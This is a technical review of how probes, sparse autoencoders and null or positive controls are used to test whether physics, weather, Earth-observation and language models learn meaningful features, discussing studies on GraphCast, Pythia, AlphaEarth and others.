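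In other networks, energy is decodable but apparently unused. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained a small network to predict a pendulum's next state from its current one, and a linear probe decoded energy with an R² of 1.00. Replacing the activation along the probe's direction with its value for another state left the prediction essentially unchanged. They found the same in a compressed layer of Poseidon-B, a fluid model with 158 million parameters. The pendulum network receives the angle and velocity, so it doesn't need the energy to predict the next state. However, the test can miss some use of the energy, because other directions may also encode it.

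Force has a similar shortcut. A body's acceleration, which is the force divided by its mass, is approximately

a ≈ [x(t + Δt) − 2x(t) + x(t − Δt)] / Δt²

Acceleration can be estimated as a linear function of three successive positions. If a network's activations linearly encode the last two positions and the predicted next one, a linear readout can recover the acceleration even if the network doesn't represent the 1/r² law. This could account for some of the 0.91 correlation in the PhyIP experiment. A better raw-input baseline would include the earlier positions and the network's own prediction of the next one. Internò and colleagues also report no results for an untrained transformer, so their comparison with raw inputs can't distinguish learned features from random ones.

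The raw-input baseline should also have the same form as the probe. Internò and colleagues probed a network for the total internal energy in a two-dimensional simulation of turbulent gas. This energy is exactly 1.5 times the pressure summed over the grid, and pressure was one of the network's four inputs. The readout on frozen activations used the same weights at every grid point and reached a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.32 for the raw-input baseline. But that baseline was a regression on all the grid values at once, so with four inputs at 128 × 128 points, it had 65,536 weights to fit from just nine simulations. A raw-input probe with the same form as the readout would need only four weights and could be exact. The formula recovered from the readout, E ≈ 1.48P, therefore shows that the activations retain information about pressure, but not that the network discovered a law.

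Their supernova simulations provide a clearer example of a false positive. The networks predicted the explosion poorly, and no linear readout of their activations correlated with energy above about 0.2. Fine-tuning a whole network raised the correlation to 0.71 and reduced the average error from 140% to 18%. But the inputs included density, pressure and temperature, which largely determine the energy, so the network could have learned the relation from the labels during fine-tuning.

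| | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The readout or fine-tuning learns the quantity itself | The readout is too weak, or fine-tuning alters the network |
| Example | Energy decoded from untrained networks | Force lost after fine-tuning |
| Control | Same method on raw inputs and on an untrained network | Same method on a network known to contain the quantity |

The oracle in the orbit study does not control for false negatives, because it never goes through fine-tuning. One could instead train the same transformer to output forces as well as positions, remove the force output, and then apply the inductive-bias probe. If the probe failed to detect the physical law in this network too, its failure to detect the law in the original would be only weak evidence that the original had not encoded it.

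### Coordinates, context and later orbit models

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the original failure to the 7,000 bins. The transformer starts with a random vector for each bin, so it has to learn from the data which bins are close together. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from these vectors with an R² of only about 0.86, and points on a circle broke up into four blurred clouds. In simpler experiments with sine waves, fewer bins gave a much better map. Liu and colleagues fitted a trend in which doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

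The bins also hide the effect of the force over short times. Over a week, gravity shifts Earth by about 0.0145 AU from where it would be if it repeated the previous week's displacement. Calculating this shift takes three successive positions, and rounding them to bins 0.0143 AU wide produces a typical error of about 0.010 AU. For outer planets, the shift is far smaller than a bin. The transformer would therefore likely predict better by fitting a curve to many past positions than by estimating the force from the last few.

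Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with continuous coordinates and added noise to the past positions during training, so that small errors would not accumulate when the network predicted many steps ahead. They then varied the context length, the number of past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 and the force with an R² of about 0.9. With only two positions, the R² for force rose to about 0.999 and the R² for the ellipse fell to about 0.9. Liu and colleagues call the long-context networks Keplerian and the short-context ones Newtonian. The Keplerian networks made better long-range predictions, so accuracy was a poor guide to how precisely a network encoded force.

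The shortcut for acceleration weakens this evidence for a Newtonian network. Any network that accurately predicts the next position from two earlier ones has the information needed for a linear readout of the force's x and y components. The strength of the force is not a linear function of positions, so decoding it is better evidence, though an untrained network would still be a useful comparison. The remedy also may not work on the original data from Vafa and colleagues, where star masses ranged from 0.5 to 5 solar masses and two positions are not enough to determine how strongly the star pulls. Two positions determine the next one in Liu and colleagues' data because every star has the same mass.

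Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the bins and trained a nearly identical transformer on 100,000 orbits. They then fine-tuned it with 25 labelled forces per orbit and measured the cosine between predicted and true force directions. The cosine averaged 0.337 for the standard transformer and 0.544 when they gave positions relative to the star and added a training objective that linked changes in a body's position to changes in its representation. But the force always points towards the star, so reversing the signs of the planet's relative coordinates gives the exact direction and a cosine of 1. Both scores suggest that the fine-tuned networks made poor use of even the planet's position. Christou and colleagues updated all the weights during fine-tuning, so this test can't show whether pre-training or fine-tuning was responsible.

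## Sparse features and their random baselines

A probe can find only a property the researcher chose in advance, such as force or stellar mass. A sparse autoencoder finds its features without labels, so it can reveal structure that nobody thought to look for. But a feature may match the concept it is named after only by chance, or because the pattern was already in the inputs.

### A cyclone feature in GraphCast

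MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, applied the method to GraphCast, a DeepMind weather model with 36.7 million parameters. GraphCast covers the globe with a mesh of 40,962 points, or nodes, and each of its 16 processing layers gives every node a vector of 512 numbers. Running it on 40 years of ERA5 weather at six-hour intervals produced 2.39 billion vectors per layer. They concentrated on layer 8, where their main autoencoder treats each vector v as follows:

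1. Subtract an offset b and multiply by an encoder matrix, which gives 4,096 scores, one per feature.
2. Keep the 32 highest scores and set the rest to zero. The results are the features' activations α.
3. Multiply each activation by its feature's direction w, a vector of length 1, and add everything up: v̂ = b + α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ + …
4. Adjust the offset, the encoder and the directions so that v̂ comes closer to v.

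If there are four features and only two may be active, scores of 3.0, 0.5, 2.0 and 0.1 give the reconstruction b + 3w₁ + 2w₃. Since each vector can use only a few features, training favours directions that capture recurring patterns. An extra term in the training loss revives features that have stopped being active.

To name features, MacMillan and Ouellette compared them with crowdsourced outlines of tropical cyclones from 2019 to 2021. For each feature, they fitted a logistic regression to predict whether a node lay inside a cyclone from that feature's activation alone. The best feature, 3243, had an F1 score of 0.48. (F1 combines the share of flagged nodes that are inside cyclones with the share of cyclone nodes that are flagged.) It was active in every major ocean basin where cyclones occur, and it followed individual storms such as Hurricane Ida.

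The best single neuron had an F1 score of only 0.01 for cyclones, which MacMillan and Ouellette describe as essentially random. But F1 is a harsh measure here, because there are about 10,000 other nodes for every cyclone node. A neuron that flagged 90% of cyclone nodes and only 2% of the others would still score about 0.009, because its false flags would outnumber its correct ones by more than 200 to 1. AUROC would give a fairer comparison because it does not depend on how rare cyclones are. For atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air that are much more common, a single neuron scored 0.30, close to the autoencoder features. No feature scored above 0.1 for atmospheric blocking, the third phenomenon in the dataset.

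Two other features followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice through the year, although GraphCast receives no data on sea ice. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the model infers it, but they acknowledge that this is only a correlation. Any signal with a similarly timed annual cycle would also follow the ice. A better test would subtract the average annual cycle from both the feature's activation and the ice extent, then check whether activation is unusually low in years with unusually little ice.

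The strongest evidence about the cyclone feature comes from an experiment in which MacMillan and Ouellette multiplied its activation by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5 at every step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida, leaving the rest of the layer unchanged. The storm was stronger at higher factors, but its path stayed mostly the same. At 1.5 the storm grew without limit, but at intermediate factors the wind and pressure around the eye stayed in the balance that physics requires.

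The feature therefore affects the storm's predicted strength, but the experiment doesn't show that this effect is specific to the feature. Multiplying its activation changes the network only where the feature is active, which is mostly inside the storm. Other features active there might have a similar effect, and MacMillan and Ouellette report no comparison with them or with random directions. They also leave open the possibility that later layers produce the balance between wind and pressure by correcting an unusual input.

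### Eighty autoencoders on the same model

In a second study, *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (October 2026), Liu, Li and colleagues tested whether the cyclone feature depends on the particular autoencoder. At each of GraphCast's 16 layers, they trained five autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. They compared the features with 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019, using each storm's position, intensity and pressure pattern.

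At layer 8, the best feature's median F1 for position ranged from 0.345 to 0.512 across the five seeds. Its lead over the second-best feature ranged from 0.027 to 0.308, so in one autoencoder two features matched cyclones almost equally well. GraphCast was the same each time, so these differences come entirely from the autoencoders, and any single "cyclone feature" is partly a product of the training run that found it.

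Liu and colleagues also measured how widely each attribute was spread over the features, using the participation ratio formula with the features' scores in place of eigenvalues. In their main autoencoder, the effective number of features was 18.5 for position, 59.5 for pressure pattern and 703 for intensity. They found a similar arrangement across seeds, with several features related to each attribute and some related to both position and pressure. They note that this overlap may partly reflect the storms themselves, since a cyclone's low pressure always occurs at the cyclone's position.

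The most informative result from Liu and colleagues is that, from layer 8 onward, the activation of the best feature in each layer matched the storm's position six hours later, the time GraphCast is predicting, better than its current position. In the first seven layers, the best feature matched the current position at least as well. Liu and colleagues had selected each feature for its match with the current position, which makes the result more convincing. The result is also hard to explain as a pattern copied from the inputs, which do not contain the storm's future position. However, GraphCast receives the weather from six hours earlier as well as the current weather, so a simple extrapolation of the storm's path could be enough. The study did not test an untrained network or change any features.

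### Autoencoders on untrained networks

An untrained network is a useful baseline for autoencoders as well as for probes. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this control on Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the original models and on three kinds of random network:

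- the model as it was before any training
- a copy with every weight replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance as in the trained model
- a similar copy that kept the trained word vectors.

As a further control, they kept the trained weights but gave every word a new random vector each time it occurred, which removes the structure of the text.

A language model scored the features automatically. For each feature, it wrote an explanation based on passages in which the feature was active, then judged whether the words marked in a set of passages fit that explanation. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the AUROC curves for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control with random word vectors scored near chance. The autoencoders' reconstructions were also often about as accurate for the random networks as for the trained ones. In the smallest models, however, the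 random networks scored lower than the trained ones.

Heap and colleagues also cite work in which comparisons with random networks showed clearer differences. Automatic scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones, and autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. The result of the comparison therefore depends on the data, model size and measure.

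Random networks do well because they pass on the structure of their inputs. Suppose each input x is a sum of a few active patterns, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the patterns and z is a list of mostly zero strengths. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The random layer changes only the directions of the patterns, not their strengths z, so an autoencoder that could recover z from the inputs can often still recover it after the layer. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, but Heap and colleagues found in toy examples that small random networks with such steps preserve this sparsity and may even increase it.

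The trained and random networks still had different kinds of features. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words. Entropy is 0 for a feature that responds to one word and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. In the trained models, entropy increased with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract ideas. In the random networks it stayed low, and many features detected only one word, such as "trainers" or "papers". Such features get high scores because they are easy to explain.

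A cyclone is likewise present in GraphCast's inputs, as very low pressure surrounded by strong winds. A random layer would turn this into an unusual activation vector, and an autoencoder could easily give that vector its own feature. MacMillan and Ouellette trained an autoencoder on an untrained GraphCast. The resulting features had daily and annual cycles, as those from the trained model did, so the cycles come at least partly from the weather data. The 20 most active features mainly responded to fixed regions of the globe, whereas those from the trained model looked more like weather patterns.

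This comparison was only visual, and it did not include cyclones, which are too rare to produce many of the most active features. The best F1 for cyclones in the untrained network is still missing. If it were around 0.4, feature 3243's match with cyclones would mostly reflect structure already in the input, whereas if it were 0.05, nearly all of the match would come from training.

### Autoencoders with random parts

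The other baseline keeps the trained model but prevents part of the autoencoder from learning. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested whether autoencoders recover features that are known to exist. They generated vectors of 100 numbers, each vector the sum of about 20 active features out of 3,200. Three of the four autoencoder designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features (one found 3 of the 3,200). The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features.

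Both GraphCast studies used TopK, so this failure may not apply to them directly. But when some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other designs recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were the most common ones. Cyclones are also rare, appearing at about one node in 10,000.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on the language model Gemma-2-2B. A frozen decoder keeps each feature's direction at its random starting value, so the autoencoder can only learn when to use it. A frozen encoder instead fixes the pattern each feature responds to, and the autoencoder learns the direction. A "soft-frozen" decoder lets each direction move but keeps its cosine similarity with the starting direction at 0.8 or more.

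| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | Up to 0.78 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |

The two columns come from different autoencoder designs. The causal editing score measures whether changing features alters one fact and leaves others alone, for example whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still says Parisians speak French. On automatic interpretability, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. When a classifier had to recognise a concept, such as a text's language or sentiment, from a single feature, the frozen decoder and the fully trained autoencoder both scored 0.70. With tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with almost any concept, whether or not their directions mean anything.

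Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders, but the closest matches come mostly from the soft-frozen version, which is far from random. Among 73,728 random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional space, the one closest to a given target has a cosine with it of only about 0.09. A cosine limit of 0.8 lets that direction turn by 37 degrees, which can raise its cosine with the target to about 0.67. The soft-frozen decoder can therefore learn to approximate a real feature. The strictly frozen versions are better random baselines, and they do clearly worse on reconstruction and causal editing. The results are strong evidence against relying on single-feature classification, but weaker evidence against the other measures.

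### The frozen decoder in Earth models

The main tests of both baselines used language models, but Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) included a frozen decoder when they studied AlphaEarth and Tessera in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. Both models condense a year of satellite data into one vector for each ten-metre pixel. The researchers trained autoencoders with 1,024 features, of which an average of 16 were active per pixel, and compared the features with maps of 20 groups of concepts, such as water and cropland. A feature matched a group if its activation identified the group's pixels with an AUROC of at least 0.65.

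| AlphaEarth | Raw dimensions | Trained autoencoder | Frozen decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept groups matched | Median of 12 | At most one for 88% of features | At most one for 89% of features |
| Median distance over which activations stay correlated | 1,240 km | 20 to 33 km | 23 km |
| Variance left unexplained | – | 2.7% | 22% |

The frozen decoder's random directions do as well as the trained features in the first two rows, because both results follow from sparsity. Without that baseline, the rows would suggest that the autoencoder had separated the raw dimensions into specific, local concepts. If a feature is active on 30% of a group's pixels and nowhere else, its AUROC is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, just enough for a match. The average feature is active on only 1.6% of all pixels, so most features can't match even one large group, and 80% of the trained features matched none.

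Training clearly improves reconstruction, and it raised the number of individual map classes that at least one feature matched from 129 to 140. But the synthetic data showed that lower reconstruction error does not establish that the features correspond to real concepts.

Benson and colleagues also looked for features that divide broad classes into useful subtypes. For one feature that responds to woody vegetation, 80% of the 2,000 most active patches lay in a tropical rainforest climate. This doesn't establish that it is a rainforest feature, because when they divided forest patches at random into compact regions of the same size, the divisions agreed with climate and vegetation maps about as well. Climate varies smoothly, so almost any feature confined to one part of the world will match some climate zone.

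This control tests the autoencoder rather than AlphaEarth itself. The trained and frozen autoencoders both use AlphaEarth's vectors, so their equal scores do not show that AlphaEarth learned nothing about land cover. Testing that would require an untrained copy of AlphaEarth.

### Features that come and go in a fluid model

In *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) looked for features with a stable physical role in Walrus, a 1.3-billion-parameter model of fluids and similar systems. They trained an autoencoder with 22,528 features on Walrus's middle block and examined a simple case, layers of fluid sliding past each other. To choose which features to study, they ranked them by the correlation over time between each feature's total activation and enstrophy, the square of the fluid's local rate of rotation summed over the whole area.

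In the main simulation, the highest rank correlation with enstrophy was 0.85. When Rosenfeld and Sonnewald shuffled the enstrophy values in time, 1% of correlations exceeded 0.30, compared with about 10% before shuffling. They conclude that enstrophy is not specific enough to pick out the important features.

The shuffle also removes the flow's trend over time, so the threshold of 0.30 is too low. Friction tends to reduce enstrophy as such a flow evolves, so any feature that steadily strengthens or fades during the simulation, for whatever reason, will correlate with enstrophy. A better test would compare many simulations at the same time step and check whether the feature is more active in those with more enstrophy.

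Rosenfeld and Sonnewald then mapped where the top features were active. At step 15, the ten best features behaved very similarly in two simulations with different viscosity. For example, one feature was active in columns of fluid moving in one direction, and another in columns moving in the opposite direction. By later steps this agreement had largely disappeared, and a third simulation had little coherent structure even among its own top features. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald describe the consistency as intermittent, and the features did not correspond cleanly to standard physical quantities.

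The early agreement may come from the inputs, because these flows all begin as simple columns and become more complicated as vortices form. An untrained Walrus would be a useful comparison. If its features also agreed at step 15 and diverged later, the pattern would come from the flows. The later disagreement does not show that Walrus lacks physical knowledge, because the autoencoder may have split one physical role among several features, as in GraphCast, or the relevant information may be in another layer.

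### Explanations that are empty but pass

A baseline shows how well a method does when there is nothing to find. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) extends this idea to any test used to accept a scientific claim, and defines three rates:

- The null acceptance rate is the share of deliberately empty or wrong candidates that the test accepts.
- The positive acceptance rate is the share of genuine candidates that it accepts.
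- The consequence agreement rate is the share of accepted candidates, nulls excluded, that also pass an independent test of what the claim implies.

The study's clearest example comes from physics, where scientists often try to describe a complicated system with a few variables. A common requirement, called closure, is that the variables' current values are enough to predict their future values. A description that replaces the system's whole state with the number zero meets this requirement perfectly, because zero stays zero, but it contains no information. It passed the closure test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems and failed on the other five only because of numerical errors such as division by zero.

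A second test checks whether the original system's observable quantities can be reconstructed from the reduced description. It uses a form of R² and requires a score above 0.5, so a constant description fails by definition. It rejected the empty description on all 129 chaotic systems. On artificial systems with known answers, the closure test alone accepted 47 of 72 nulls (65%), while the two tests together rejected all 72 and accepted all 24 correct reductions. On the chaotic systems, however, the study's own search method found no reduction that passed both tests, so the results there do not show that the tests would accept a good one.

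The study applies the same approach to three other tasks. In one, it transfers a conservation law from one physical system to another. A test comparing the systems' structure accepted two of six deliberately broken cases. A test of whether the target system conserved the quantity rejected all six and accepted all six genuine cases. In the other two tasks, a second test distinguished redundant variables from true symmetries and kept small calibration errors from affecting the inference of a missing charge.

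### A rotated map between two protein models

The same study tests the claim that a linear map translates one ESM-2 protein model's activations into another's. A map counted as correct if it had an R² above 0.5 on new proteins or if the CKA between the two models was above 0.5. The study then rotated the map's output at random, which ruins the translation. Median R² fell from 0.47 to −0.64, but CKA stayed at 0.65 because it compares the two models' activations without using the map. Over three pairs of models, this rule accepted 12 of 15 nulls, always because of CKA. It rejected only the three in which the second model had random weights.

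The study instead intervened on the first model, changing its activations at one position in a protein. It passed the change through the map and added the result to the second model. If the map is right, both models' predictions for hidden amino acids should shift the same way. The median correlation between the shifts was 1.00 for the genuine map and 0.01 for the rotated one. The combined tests rejected all 15 nulls.

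CKA is mathematically certain to fail here, and researchers who use it to compare models overall are not making a claim about any particular map. R² alone would have rejected every null, but also some of the genuine maps, whose median R² was below 0.5. The intervention is more informative because it tests what matters for the output, but it does not show that the translation is complete. The map missed about half of the variance (R² = 0.47), and the correlation of 1.00 shows only that the missing half had little effect on the predicted amino acids.

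### Enrichment and ablation

The study's last experiment again used sparse autoencoders, on Pythia language models with 160 and 410 million parameters. It named each feature after the next word (or fragment of a word) with the highest enrichment, and accepted the name if the enrichment was above 4. For example, if "development" is the next word at 1% of the positions where a feature is active but only 0.01% of all positions, the word's enrichment for that feature is 100.

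None of the 16 null features was accepted. But the nulls, such as random directions and rarely active features, scored at most 1.2, whereas the strongest real features in each model scored 137 to 187. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* concedes that nulls this easy to reject test little.

The study then selected the 150 most enriched features from each of four layers and ablated them one at a time, by subtracting the feature's contribution from the activations. If a feature is specific to a word, removing it should raise the model's prediction error more where that word comes next (ΔL_word) than elsewhere (ΔL_other). The test statistic is

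S = (ΔL_word − ΔL_other) / standard error of the difference

and a feature passed if S exceeded 1.96 and the error for its own word increased. To check that removing any active feature would not do the same, the study compared each one with others that were about as active but had different names.

Of the 405 highly enriched features that the study could test, 45% passed the ablation test, compared with 0.5% of the matched controls. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 29 to 58 percentage points. Enrichment is therefore evidence about what a feature does, but slightly more than half of the highly enriched features failed the test. The team changed several details of the analysis after a first run, in which 46% of the features and 7% of the controls passed, so the main result does not depend on those changes.

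Another 191 features dropped out because their word was too rare in the test data. For 118 of them, the word was "send" from the name "Townsend", which occurred 140 times in a single article. One document can evidently produce very high enrichment. In biology, a feature could similarly appear to represent a protein function because one family of near-identical proteins dominates the examples.

### What ablation can miss

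The 55% of features that failed may have the wrong names, or ablation may have missed their effects, which can happen when features are redundant. Suppose two features, a and b, both have the value 1 and the output is min(1, a + b). Removing either one leaves the output at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. Ablating one feature at a time would suggest that neither matters. Several features in GraphCast follow cyclones, so they could easily be redundant in this way.

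Adding a feature where it is normally absent can reveal an effect that ablation misses. In the example, raising a from 0 to 1 when b is 0 changes the output from 0 to 1. The study tested the same 405 features this way, and 65% passed. In all, 70% passed at least one of the two tests, including 100 of the 222 features that had failed ablation. Redundancy may explain some of these 100 passes, but the addition test had no matched controls, so some may be false.

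Noise can also hide an effect. The study required only 30 occurrences of a word. With 30 occurrences, the standard error is roughly ten times as large as with 3,000, so the effect must be roughly ten times as large to pass. Ablation can also miss an effect if the researcher measures it in the wrong place. In Geneformer, for example, removing attention heads in later layers could not change attention weights read from an earlier layer.

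A positive control shows whether a test can detect an effect that should be there. For each word, the study calculated the direction in which a small change to the activations would most increase the model's prediction of that word, then ablated this direction. In the smaller model, the test detected an effect for 90% of these directions and 40% of the enriched features. If the test were equally sensitive to both, the true share of enriched features with an effect would be about 0.40/0.90 = 44%. The true share could be higher, because the control directions should have unusually strong effects and the test may miss weaker ones.

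In the larger model, the positive controls failed. At layer 8, the test detected only 7% of them, and for the other 93%, ablation harmed predictions of the word less than predictions of other words. Yet 42% of the enriched features at that layer passed the same test, so it can evidently detect some effects there. The problem is probably the control directions, which describe the effect of a very small change, while ablation can be a large one. Without a working positive control, we can conclude little from the features that failed in this model.

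The same controls would improve tests of GraphCast's cyclone feature. Researchers could ablate it alone, then together with the other features that track cyclones, to test for redundancy. As matched controls, they could change features that are equally active in the same storms but correspond to something else. As a positive control, they could shift the activations directly along the direction that most affects the storm's predicted central pressure, gradually increasing the shift until the forecast changes.
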